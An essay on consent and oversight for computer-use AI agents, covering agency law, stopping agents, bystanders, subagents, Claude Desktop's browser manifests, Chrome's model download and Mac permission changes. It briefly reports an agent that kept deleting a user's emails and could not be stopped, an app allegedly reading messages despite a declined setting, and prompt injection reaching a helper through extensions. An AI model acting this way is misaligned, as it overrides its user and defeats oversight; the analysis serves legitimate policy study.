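The law is stricter about disloyalty, such as an agent using the principal's confidential information for his own purposes. Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to this only after the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only for a specific act or a type of act that she could reasonably expect. Telling him "Do whatever you need to" wouldn't be enough. If the same standard applied to AI, a general permission to read her mailbox would not let the developer train new models on her letters.

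### Where the comparison breaks down

Under the Restatement, only people and organizations can be agents, so these duties don't bind a computer-use agent directly, but they are still a useful standard for its design. Kolt (2025) finds in *Governing AI Agents* that the problems agency law addresses carry over to AI agents better than its solutions do.

The duty to inform assumes an agent who knows things and can report them honestly. Researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI model "knows" or whether its account is accurate. Loyalty is also uncertain, since companies build agents for profit and the user may not notice when the company's interests conflict with hers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes a related point about developers who put their own values ahead of the user's benefit, and recommends training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law.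 This defends delegation on the user's terms but would do little for the gym member, and Kolt warns that an agent faithful to one person can act at the expense of everyone else.

Kolt then identifies problems with the usual ways of controlling agents. Rewards and penalties work on people because they care about money, freedom and reputation, but an AI agent doesn't by default. Making it care could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of its failures also come from incompetence, which rewards wouldn't fix. Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than a person can follow, and using a second AI to monitor the first adds another system that can fail. Dismissal may be costly or may not work.

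Kolt's main example is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, where almost any decision is hard to judge. Expense claims are much easier to judge because the user can compare them with her receipts, but she can't so easily check what else the agent read. Fines matter to the company that built the agent, though not to the agent itself, so comparing the agent to a human bookkeeper is less flawed if the developer is treated as the party with something to lose. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law generally doesn't let people escape the consequences of acting through others, so the user may have something to lose as well.

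### Can finding out and stopping replace watching?

If the bookkeeper's client can rely on reports and the power to dismiss him, perhaps an agent's user can too. Whether this works depends largely on timing. Being able to find out and stop the agent is an adequate substitute for watching it when the user can discover a problem, and then stop the agent or reverse the action, before the harm becomes permanent.

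Suppose an agent files an incorrect claim for an employee at 2 am on a Tuesday, and her employer pays claims on Friday. She finds the mistake at breakfast and withdraws the claim in five minutes, so she lost nothing by not watching. An email to her manager that mentions a medical appointment is different, because she would have almost no time to undo the mistake. Watching would help only if she could stop the agent before it pressed Send.

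Watching an agent helps a user notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't help them stop the agent faster. Summer Yue found this when OpenClaw kept deleting her emails and she could not stop it from her phone. She had the right to stop it, and under the Restatement of Agency, a human agent's authority ends as soon as he has notice that the principal has revoked it. Matt Robb, by contrast, says he learned of the sale too late.

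Jenkins and colleagues arrive at similar requirements for human oversight in general. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for escalating and correcting problems. They also warn that the overseer may see only the final result when the problem began in an earlier step, and that a confident account from the agent can make the overseer less critical.

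For actions that the user can undo, a prompt, accurate report and a working stop command can be as good as watching, and are probably better than watching inattentively. For actions that the user can't undo, neither is enough, and the agent needs clear authority beforehand. Disclosing information can't be undone, even when the disclosure looks trivial. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table there and books another, but the first restaurant still has the address.

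### People who never agreed

A user can choose to put her own interests at risk, but not other people's. An agent that searches her mailbox reads what her friends wrote, and one that takes screenshots may capture a colleague's message as it arrives. Suleyman's Christmas-shopping agent would follow a whole family's conversation with only one member's permission.

It would be unreasonable to require a user to get consent from everyone who emails her. People who write to a company director know that an assistant may open the letter, and a hotel that sends an invoice has little reason to object if software reads it. But a sister who writes about her divorce is trusting the user to be careful with the news. The user may have no right to pass it to a company that stores it, even if the user agreed to that when installing the program.

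A sensible minimum is that a user can't give an agent permissions she doesn't have. If she isn't allowed to open her housemate's folder on a shared computer, her agent shouldn't open it either. Sometimes the agent should have fewer permissions than she has. For example, a colleague may have shown her a salary list on the understanding that only she would see it. The law also recognizes that some acts can't be delegated.

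The agent can affect her housemates without opening anything of theirs. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries could reveal when a home is empty, which matters to everyone who lives there. They ask whose consent should govern effects on bystanders and leave the question open, but suggest that when several people share the risk, the group may need to negotiate. Four housemates could do that, but the stranger who drove to Robb's house could not have known there was anything to negotiate. For people like him, protection has to come from limits on the agent, such as not telling strangers that someone is at home when the agent doesn't know whether anyone is.

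### Consent through a chain of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. To get the missing invoice, the user's agent might contact the hotel's agent, which might contact a booking company's. The user approved the first agent and may not know the others exist.

Under the common law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that she agrees. Kolt notes an exception for emergencies in which he can't reach her and must act to protect her interests. A missing invoice at 2 am is not such an emergency. The subagent takes on the first agent's duties to the principal, including confidentiality, and the first agent is responsible to her for what the subagent does. DeMott cites a case in which a court held that an investment bank, as a subagent, could be bound by a duty of confidentiality even though it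 had signed no confidentiality agreement.

The hotel's agent wouldn't be a subagent in this sense, since it works for the hotel. It owes the user much less, so her own agent should give it only what the request requires, perhaps her name and the dates of her stay. Her agent might also start a helper to sort the replies. That helper should have no more authority than her agent, and preferably less.

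Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user revokes her consent partway through a task, another agent may continue as if she hadn't, and others may already have stored her data. They don't think asking her to approve every step would solve this, because people soon click through such requests, as they do with cookie banners. They suggest, among other things, building fixed barriers into the software around certain sensitive actions and leaving the agent free elsewhere. Such a barrier could stop her agent from sending her home address to a hotel's agent. Once the address has been sent, shutting down her agent won't retrieve it, and she may be unable to find out who else received it.

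## May an agent be installed or switched on without asking?

A developer should ask before giving software the ability to act in a user's accounts, even if the software then sits idle. In practice, consent is harder to judge when a user installs one program and something extra comes with it, because the developer can argue that her agreement to the program covered the extra part.

The best-documented case concerns Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac app. In April 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff was debugging his own software when he found a file from Anthropic in his Brave browser's folder. He had installed Claude Desktop earlier, but never a Claude browser extension. He published the details on his blog, That Privacy Guy, in *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

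### What Claude Desktop put on the Mac

The file is a Native Messaging manifest. Browsers keep extensions in a sandbox, so an extension can't normally start other programs on the computer. Native Messaging is the standard way around this in Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers. A program puts the manifest, a short text file, in a folder the browser checks. The manifest names a helper program and lists the extensions that may use it. When a listed extension tries to connect, the browser starts the helper outside the sandbox, with the user's own access to the computer.

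Claude's manifest pointed to a helper inside the Claude app and approved three extensions in advance. One is the Claude extension in the Chrome Web Store. Hanff doesn't identify the other two.

On a second Mac he found seven identical copies, in the folders for Arc, Brave, Chrome, Chromium, Edge, Opera and Vivaldi. His list of installed applications includes only Brave and Chrome from that group, so five copies were for browsers that weren't installed (he counts four). The Chrome copy dated from December 2025 and the other six from January.

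Claude Desktop rewrote all seven files on 16 April, and its logs recorded 31 rounds of installation. Hanff concludes that the app rewrites the files at every launch, so any that a user deletes will return the next time she opens it. His audit doesn't include a test deletion, but the repeated rewriting makes their return very likely.

The helper does nothing until one of the three extensions calls it. Together they could then let Claude act on any site where the user is signed in. Hanff's list of what they can do includes reading pages, filling in forms and recording the session. He took the list from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a separate product with its own manifest. It is reasonable to infer that the desktop version has similar abilities, but he didn't test this in his audit.

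### Is it spyware?

The security researcher Noah Kenney confirmed the finding about the files but disputed the word "spyware", according to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) also rejects the label, but criticizes Anthropic for adding the files silently and giving attackers more to target.

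They seem right about the label "spyware", which ordinarily means software that collects information about someone without their knowledge. Hanff offers no evidence that the helper collected anything. He is more careful in his text than in his title, and calls what he found a dormant "spyware capability".

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Hanff in public. On 21 April he gave the company 72 hours to remove the manifests, in a letter he posted on That Privacy Guy. Malwarebytes looked for a reply the next day and found none, and eWeek reported on 27 April that Anthropic had not commented publicly. According to Hanff, the app was still writing the manifests that day.

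Anthropic has since built a browser into the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, the built-in browser needs no extension and shares nothing from the user's own browser unless she chooses to. Many tasks therefore no longer need a link to her browser. But Anthropic doesn't present the change as a response to Hanff, and it is unclear whether current versions of Claude Desktop still write the manifests.

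### Chrome's model and Windows Recall

In May Hanff accused Google of much the same thing. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* describes a Chrome profile that he created on 23 April for automated website tests and that nobody had ever typed or clicked in. The Mac's record of file changes shows that Chrome created a folder for Gemini Nano, a small Google AI model, the following afternoon and had the 4 GB model in place 14 and a half minutes later. An Engadget reporter then found the file on their own Mac, according to *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*.

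The model is a stored file, not an agent. Chrome runs it to produce text for features such as scam detection and help with writing, but it can't open a page or press a button on its own. Downloading it uses disk space and bandwidth, possibly most of a month's data on a capped connection, but the user keeps control of her accounts. Claude's manifest is only 411 bytes but could help an agent act in her bank account, so a file's size is a poor guide to whether the developer should have asked.

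Google's documentation does mention that Chrome may download AI models in the background (PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*). The head of Chrome, Parisa Tabriz, replied that users could opt out, according to That Privacy Guy's *Google quietly removes on device AI privacy claim*. If a user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again unless the user turns the feature off in settings (TweakTown's *Google Chrome silently downloads a 4GB AI model on your PC*). Hanff also found that one switch on Google's side turned on both the download and the settings section for on-device AI. If he is right, the user could not have refused before the download was due to start.

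Microsoft, by contrast, dropped its plan to turn on Windows Recall by default. Recall takes frequent screenshots of a PC and makes them searchable. When Microsoft announced it in May 2024, it planned to have Recall on by default on a new class of PCs. Security researchers showed that other programs could read the stored history. In June, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup, and postponed the release. Recall reached the general public in April 2025. It doesn't act on a user's behalf, but it starts recording as soon as it is on. Had it been on by default, a user who didn't know about it would have built up a searchable history of her activity.

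Defaults matter because most people never change them. That can be a good reason to turn a feature on for everyone, such as a scam warning that helps people who would never look for it. It is a bad reason when the feature can act in someone's accounts, because a user who overlooks the opt-out will unknowingly have a program on her computer that can send email in her name. If the feature is opt-in instead, a user who overlooks it only misses a convenience, which she can still turn on later.

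### The European rule

Since 2002, Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known as the reason for cookie banners, has covered storing information on a user's "terminal equipment", which includes her laptop, and reading what is already there. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice* quotes the main condition, that the user has consented after receiving "clear and comprehensive information". Consent isn't needed if the storage serves only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

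The cookie rule applies whether or not the information is personal, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also reads the word "storage" broadly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) calls its reading "very wide". Placing a manifest in a browser's folder therefore almost certainly counts as storage. It is harder to say whether an exception applies, and the EDPB guidelines expressly don't cover the exceptions.

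Hanff argues that none does. He asked for a desktop app, which works without a link to any browser, and he had no Claude extension. A file for a browser that isn't on the computer can hardly be necessary.

Anthropic hasn't put forward its side, so this is a reconstruction. Every program writes files during installation, and nobody expects to approve each one. Arguably, a user who installs Claude Desktop has requested the whole product, including its ability to work with a browser. When she later adds the extension, it needs a manifest to reach the app, and putting that file there in advance lets the extension work immediately.

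This defence is fairly strong for one of the seven files, and only for some users. Someone who has added the extension to Chrome has requested a service that can't work without a manifest in Chrome's folder. Until then, the file is merely convenient, not "strictly necessary". For browsers that aren't installed, the defence seems hopeless. The remaining argument is that consent to install the app also covered the manifests, but it is hard to see how users had "clear and comprehensive" information if nothing on the screen mentioned them. Hanff probably has the better case on Article 5(3). His further claim, that Anthropic committed a crime under Maltese law, is less certain and depends on whether installing the app authorized the change.

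Article 5(3) is also unclear about shared computers. It accepts consent from the "subscriber or user" but doesn't specify whose consent counts when they are different people. A parent who pays for the internet connection might therefore be able to consent for a teenager who has his own account on the family PC, even if the teenager never learns what the parent agreed to.

No regulator seems to have ruled on the manifests. Hanff complained to Malta's data protection commissioner on 27 April. According to his account on That Privacy Guy, which quotes the emails, the office passed the complaint to Ireland on 5 May because Anthropic's European company is there. That is normal under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which gives one national authority the lead in cross-border cases, but the ePrivacy Directive has no such arrangement. On 8 May the Maltese office said it couldn't investigate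 the ePrivacy part of the complaint because the company has no establishment in Malta, and advised him to complain to the Irish regulator directly. He doubts that Ireland will investigate that part for a laptop in Malta, and says he will ask the European Commission to act against Malta.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December. The statement reports commitments from several companies not to train AI models on private messages that their agents can reach. It names no company and doesn't discuss installation.

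The consent rule may change. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that EU governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. It would keep consent for most cookies, with a closed list of six purposes that don't need it, and a website that had received a refusal would have to wait four months before asking again. By contrast, if Hanff is right, Claude Desktop restores a deleted manifest at the next launch without asking. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, so the current rule still applies.

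### The American approach and Sony BMG

US regulators have mostly dealt with spyware through a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Some states also have specific spyware laws. California's 2004 law covers software that reinstalls itself after the user has removed it, but only if someone used intentionally deceptive means, and Hanff's findings don't establish that Anthropic did.

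The closest precedent is the copy-protection software that the record company Sony BMG put on music CDs. In 2005 it shipped more than 12 million CDs with the software, of which about 7 million were sold (TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks*). Buyers had to accept a licence agreement to play the music on a computer. The FTC (2007) alleged that the packaging didn't adequately mention the software. It also said that the software opened security holes and was ["unreasonably difficult to uninstall"](FTC).

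Sony BMG settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) allows it to install such software only after the screen shows a notice that the buyer can't avoid and can easily understand, and the buyer then clicks a button that clearly starts the installation. The company may not hide the files or give them misleading names, and must provide a reasonable way to uninstall the software, which includes removing every file it added and restoring whatever it altered. Sony BMG also had to pay up to $150 towards repairs for buyers who had damaged their computers trying to remove one of the programs.

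The order binds only Sony BMG and expires in June 2027 unless a new complaint extends it, but it is still a good standard for judging other software. By Hanff's account, Claude Desktop would fail its requirements to notify users and have them click to agree, and removing the file is inconvenient at best because it comes back after being deleted. Claude Desktop does better on concealment. The manifest has Anthropic's name in its filename and sits where browsers look for such files, although Apple hides the surrounding folder by default. Hanff fairly objects that "browser extension" sounds too harmless for what the file allows, but using that term is far from disguising the file.

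In the US, the FTC would also have difficulty showing that Anthropic's practice was unfair, because it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. It could point to security holes and repair bills in the Sony BMG case, but it would have much less to point to with an unused text file.

### Is a dormant capability harmless?

The argument that the manifest is harmless is roughly that nothing can happen until the user adds an extension, and that Claude Desktop already runs with her access to the computer, so the manifest gives Anthropic little that it didn't have. On this argument, if she never adds the extension, she will never notice any difference.

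Most of this is true, but Hanff overstates the danger in one respect. He writes that without the manifest, an attacker would have to add one, which would require either a prompt to the user or extra privileges. Malicious software already running on the Mac could presumably add one with neither, since Hanff himself found that Claude Desktop added seven that way.

The manifest makes more difference to an attacker who controls only an extension. Someone who takes over one of the three approved extensions could send out a malicious update. The extension can't write a manifest from inside the browser's sandbox, but if Claude Desktop has already put one there, the extension can start the helper outside the sandbox. Instructions planted in web pages might also reach the helper through an uncompromised extension, since such attacks sometimes succeed. For a user who never installs any of the extensions,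 the manifest has no benefit and still adds a small risk, because an employer could install one for her.

Hanff's other reply is that later consent doesn't cover the manifest. A user who eventually adds the extension to Chrome agrees only to the extension in Chrome. Nobody asks her about the file that was already there, or about the copies for six other browsers. This seems right but limited. If the extension's request explained that it connects to a program outside the browser, her consent could cover that connection from then on, but not the months before or a browser she installs next year.

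A stronger objection would hold even if the manifest were perfectly secure. Anthropic controls both the helper and the extensions, and can update them. Software that was dormant when someone inspected it may therefore not stay dormant, and it may gain new abilities while the user still doesn't know it exists. She can't follow news about its flaws or decide that she no longer wants it.

### What a request at installation should contain

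Hanff suggests a short dialog when the app first opens, asking whether the user would like Claude to control her browser and explaining that this requires a "browser integration". That would have been a great improvement. But it leaves out the most important fact, which is that the agent can act wherever she is signed in. A better version might read:

> **Let Claude use Chrome?** Claude will be able to read pages, click and type in Chrome, including on sites where you are signed in, such as your email or bank. It can do this while you are using other programs. If you choose "Not now", the rest of Claude will still work. You can turn this off at any time in Settings.

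The two buttons would be "Allow in Chrome" and "Not now". The app should show the request before it writes anything, and separately from the licence agreement, since Sony BMG's buyers had clicked through a licence agreement. The request names one browser because the user is deciding only about that browser. If she adds Edge later, the app can ask again. If the agent can also run on a schedule or after she closes the window, the request has to include that too.

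The user's answer should also last. Settings should list every link the app has made to other programs, as Hanff proposes, and a link the user removes should stay removed. The app should ask again before an update lets the agent do something substantially new, such as control the whole desktop instead of one browser. On a shared computer, it should ask each person when they first sign in, even if an administrator has already said yes for the machine. People who received the software without being asked should be told the next time they open the app, and the link should stay off until they answer. Hanff would accept a notice with a one-click way to remove it, though he concedes that an opt-in would be better.

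Asking users for consent has limits. When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension in August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the security risks of browser agents (Willison (2025)). He is probably right that most people can't judge how likely an attack is, but they can still decide whether they want a program that can use their email.

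## How do other programs ask for permission, and does the comparison hold?

Computer-use agents mostly depend on permissions that phones, computers and online accounts already had for other software. These permissions control which data and devices a program can reach, but hardly limit what it does with that access. The comparison with older software therefore holds fairly well for switching an agent on and off, but badly for keeping it to one task.

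### What existing permissions grant

| Permission | What the user grants | For how long | What she sees | How she takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android at installation (until 2015) | Everything on the app's list, or no app | As long as the app stays installed | A list before installation | Uninstall the app |
| Phones at run time | One resource, such as location or photos | Once, while she uses the app, or until she changes it | A prompt when the app first needs the resource | Phone settings |
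| Mac: Accessibility | Operating other programs | Until she turns it off | An alert, then a switch in System Settings | The same switch |
| Mac: Screen Recording | Seeing other programs' windows | Until she turns it off, though macOS may ask again | A prompt, then a switch in System Settings | The same switch |
| Windows elevation | Administrator rights for one program | Until that program closes | A prompt, usually over a dimmed screen | Close the program, though its changes remain |
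| OAuth, for online accounts | Listed kinds of access, such as reading email | Often until she withdraws it | A consent page from the account's provider | The account's list of connected apps |
| Camera or microphone indicator | Nothing, since it only shows use | While the device is on | A light, dot or icon | Close the app or withdraw its permission |

The Mac's Accessibility permission exists for assistive tools, such as voice control for people who can't use a mouse. When an app tries to control the computer this way, an alert appears and the user must specifically grant the app access, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. Codex needs the same permission, along with Screen Recording, to operate programs on a Mac.

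OAuth is a standard that lets an app into an online account without the account's password. To connect an agent to Gmail, the user opens a Google page listing the permissions, or "scopes", the agent would get, such as reading or sending email. If she agrees, Google issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The token works from any computer, so a cloud agent can use it while her laptop is shut, and turning off the agent's permissions on her Mac won't affect it. Komando (2026), in *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, sensibly tells readers to check the connections inside their AI apps as well as the switches on their computers.

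Windows elevation prompts mainly protect the system itself, for example when a program needs administrator rights to install software for every user of the PC. An agent can file expense claims or empty a mailbox without those rights, so it could do a great deal of damage without triggering the prompt.

None of these permissions works backwards. If the user withdraws one, the program loses future access but keeps whatever it has already copied.

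### Do people notice what they are granting?

The classic study of whether users notice and understand permission requests is *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), conducted when Android still listed an app's permissions at installation. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Just 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. About two in five of the laboratory participants didn't know that the permission lists existed.

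This suggests that a thorough list at installation won't produce informed users. But the old Android list was a particularly weak test of the idea, because it appeared after people had chosen the app, used technical wording, and didn't let them refuse one item without giving up the whole app. A short question about one ability, which users can actually refuse, should work better, though the study doesn't show by how much. Felt and colleagues also found a minority who noticed the permissions and understood them reasonably well. Those people can warn others, for example in reviews.

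Even a user who reads the list can't tell from it when the app will use what she grants. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones to use for a week, with a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app used a protected resource. About 75% of the recorded requests came while the app was invisible to the user or the screen was off.

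Afterwards the researchers interviewed the participants, showing them screenshots from moments when an app had used a protected resource. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. They were more inclined to block requests they hadn't expected. A common reason for blocking was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing.

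These percentages are rough because the study had only 36 participants. Most background requests are probably harmless. Still, the study is the closest older parallel to unseen operation. Everyone in it had agreed to the permissions by installing the apps, and most objected to some of the uses when they saw them. Asking every time wouldn't have been practical, because the phones logged 27 million data points in the week, more than 100,000 a day for each person.

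Phone makers have since put more weight on whether the user is present. Android and the iPhone can both limit an app's access to location to when the user has the app in use. That rule suits a map app, but it wouldn't work for an agent meant to run overnight, while the user is away.

### Granting access by doing something

Another way to avoid both long lists and constant prompts is to treat an ordinary action as the permission. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) developed this idea in *User-Driven Access Control*. In their design, an app that needs a photo includes a camera button that belongs to the operating system, which the app can't press or disguise. When the user presses the button, the system gives the app access to the camera for that purpose. She sees no separate prompt because pressing the button already showed what she wanted. They built a prototype and concluded that the approach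 could give apps less access while interrupting people less.

The Mac already does something similar with files. If a user picks a folder in an app's file window and the app opens a document from it, macOS treats this as her intent and doesn't apply its privacy controls. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) demonstrates this with a test app. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains why this method doesn't work for a search tool, which may need to look inside every file in the Documents folder. The user can't express her intent for each file, so the tool has to ask for general consent instead.

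The method works well for part of the expense task. The user can drag last month's receipts folder into the agent's window, which shows the agent what to work on and gives it access to nothing else. It doesn't work for the mailbox, because she would have to find the hotel's invoice herself before handing it over, and finding it is part of the agent's job.

Roesner and colleagues' system accepts only authentic input from the user, because a click is good evidence of what she wants only if she made it. But an agent with Accessibility control is meant to click on her behalf. Unless the operating system can distinguish the agent's clicks from hers, the agent can press the camera button too.

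### Why one permission can cover right and wrong uses

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why the participants in the Android study could accept a permission but object to some of its uses. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it suits the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but would be appalled if he told her employer.

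Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. She calls these terms the transmission principle. For instance, patients give doctors medical information in confidence. Changing any of the five can make a proper flow improper.

In the expense example, the agent may read the hotel's invoice in the user's mailbox and send it to her employer. If it sends her doctor's letter to her employer, it uses the same two permissions, to read email and to send it. The invoice could also go to the wrong place, such as an advertising company that wants to know where she travels. A mail permission lets the agent read her email, but it doesn't distinguish invoices from letters or limit where the agent may send them.

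The theory is weak here because it starts from established norms, and few exist yet for AI agents. People broadly agree about doctors and employers, but they may not agree about whether an agent should use a year-old email from a friend to guess which restaurant she would like. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default but allows a new practice to replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. People can also disagree about whether it does.

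### Apple's statement of October 2026

Apple has long held that users should have control "over what apps are doing with their data" (*Controlling app access to files in macOS*). On 2 October 2026 it conceded that one of its permissions, Full Disk Access, was falling short. This permission lets an app read nearly every file on a Mac. Apple says this includes data from Mail, Messages and Safari, backups, and some administrative settings for all users of the machine.

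*Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes Apple's statement. Apple wrote that Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it to expose people's files, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". It added that communication apps with this access could compromise the privacy of the people their users communicate with. Apple said the risks would "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous, so it would require "very explicit user action" before granting an app this access.

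Apple didn't name a developer. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, thinks Apple was responding to a report by Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, that Meta's Muse read and uploaded his Messages database without permission. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a setting called the Messages Connector to do this. Aten says he had explicitly declined the connector and later found it switched on. Heer finds the story confusing because Aten doesn't clearly describe the circumstances.

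If Aten is right, his refusal did little to prevent access. Once an app has Full Disk Access, macOS lets it open the Messages database whether or not the user has turned on a connector inside the app. The user has to trust the developer to honor the connector setting, because macOS enforces only the Full Disk Access switch.

Gruber suggests that people bring the wrong expectations from the iPhone to the Mac. On an iPhone, a user can agree to everything Muse asks for and it still can't read her email or her encrypted messages, because no permission allows that. On a Mac, agreeing to everything gives it access to almost the whole startup drive. He thinks many Mac users assume that Apple wouldn't let them approve anything truly dangerous. He offers no survey to support this, but it is a plausible reason why careful people click "OK".

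The promised controls arrived in test versions of macOS 27.3. In the second, on 16 November, the default for an app requesting Full Disk Access became a button to choose particular folders (Tsai (2026), *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). A user who wants to grant everything has to click a red "OK" for each type of data and then enter her password. The third version adds a window that appears when an app asks for the folder that holds her email. It shows how many messages are in the folder and how old the oldest are, and warns that the app will get future messages as well (Neto (2026), *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*). This could still change before release.

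Showing a number is an improvement on the word "Mail" because it describes the user's own situation, but the new system still has fairly large gaps. Permissions that people granted before the update stay in force, so those who clicked "OK" to Muse in September won't see the new warnings unless they start again. Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs, and that users can't let it read files without also letting it change them. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, has some sympathy with the complaint that Apple's own Siri has comparable access without going through the same process. He still prefers the new system, and expects some people to try an agent because they can now confine it to a few folders.

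### Testing the comparison on the expense claims

Suppose the user gives her agent Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions so that it can file her claims. Accessibility allows much more than its name suggests. In macOS 27.2 the equivalent switch is called "Device Control and Data Access". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces Apple's description of it, which includes sending email, editing contacts, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any app on the Mac. An agent that can operate the mail program doesn't need separate permission to read the mail, since it can open the messages and look at them.

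In macOS 27.3 she can instead choose which apps the agent may control, for example Mail and her browser but not Messages. That would help by keeping the agent out of her family's group chat. But her browser is signed in to her bank as well as the claims portal, and Mail contains the letters from her doctor. She wants to limit the agent to parts of Mail and the browser, but the setting applies only to whole apps.

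Narrower permissions of the same kind would be of limited help, because a permission covers a resource whatever the reason for using it. Ordinary utilities already have this problem. In *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), the developer of Maccy, a clipboard manager, explains that his app needs Accessibility only to simulate the keystroke for "paste", but he has to request control of the whole computer to get it. In the same piece, Heer gives the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while the user types. It has to monitor the keyboard continually, and Heer expects Apple would say that a Mac has no good way to automatically tell it apart from a keylogger, a program that secretly records what people type.

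Maccy and Unclack at least each have a fixed purpose. Someone who inspects the code or watches the app for a month can say with some confidence that it only pastes or only mutes. iPhone apps must also briefly explain why they want access to the camera or location, such as "to scan your receipts". An honest explanation for a general-purpose agent could not be so specific, because the agent does whatever the user asks, in whatever way seems best at the time.

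The comparison fails most clearly when users try to predict what they are allowing. An ordinary app's developers have largely fixed its behaviour, but an agent given the same permission chooses its steps at run time, partly on the basis of emails and web pages written by other people. It may open a letter from the user's doctor because it searched for "invoice" and the surgery had sent one. No one had decided on that step when the user clicked "Allow", so the permission request couldn't have included it. Some developers are now building permission systems around the task instead of the resource.

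### Where the comparison does hold

People already accept several kinds of software that work unseen with broad access, and each has something to offer as a model.

A scheduled script is a short program that runs at a set time, for example to rename new receipts at midnight. It has no window for requesting permission, so a Mac looks for the app that started it and applies that app's permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) calls this the attribution chain, and notes that many people give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's command window, for this reason. An agent started from Terminal would presumably inherit that access too, even if the user granted it years earlier for something else.

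Unlike an agent, a script does what is written in it. Its owner can read it, or ask someone who can, and try it on copies of her files. She can get some of the same assurance from an agent by having it write a script, checking the script, and scheduling that instead of the agent. This works for renaming receipts but not for chasing a missing invoice.

Remote support is the nearest match, because a technician who takes over a customer's screen can reach everything she can and decides what to do as he goes. People put up with this because the customer normally starts the session herself, for one problem, can see the pointer moving and can end the session. Two of these conditions transfer easily to agents, since permission can cover a single job and end when the job does. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a new Mac option to make an app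 ask every time it needs access. This is a step in the same direction, but it is of little use when nobody is there to answer, such as at 2 am.

OpenAI already requires separate permission for one form of unwatched work. It says Codex can use apps on a locked Mac only if the user has turned on a setting for this. The Mac then unlocks briefly for the agent while Codex covers every display, and it locks again if anyone touches the keyboard or pointer. These measures protect the user from passers-by, but they don't limit what the agent does with the apps the user has allowed. Still, it is a good idea to ask about unseen operation separately from general computer use, because a user may be happy with one and not the other.

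Like agents, many browser extensions can read and change the pages a user visits without any visible sign. Chrome lets the user restrict an extension to certain sites, or to the moments when she clicks on it. If an update needs substantially more access, Chrome turns the extension off until she agrees. Agents could follow both rules, but the rule about updates would miss some important changes, because a developer can give an agent a more capable model without needing new permission.

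Indicators work less well for agents than for cameras. A camera light is informative because the camera is usually off. The macOS 27.3 test version shows a blue sign in the menu bar whenever one app controls another through the new setting, and Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, complains that his trusted utilities keep it lit all day. He expects to miss an app that is misusing its access as a result. Someone whose agent works most of the time would have the same problem.

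Background updates show that people can reasonably agree to changes they will never inspect. Few users want to approve each security fix, and delaying fixes would leave them exposed. A Mac lists some of the programs that may run in the background under Login Items & Extensions, and SecureMac's *CrashStealer, macOS 27 Betas, Privacy Risks, and the Rise of AI Agents* advises checking unfamiliar entries without assuming they are malicious. Agents belong on a list like that. But an update goes to millions of computers in much the same form, so if it breaks something, other people will find out and complain, often before a given user notices. When an agent spends a night working on one person's expenses, that work happens once, on her accounts, and she may be the only one who can discover a mistake.

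## Do confirmation prompts protect users?

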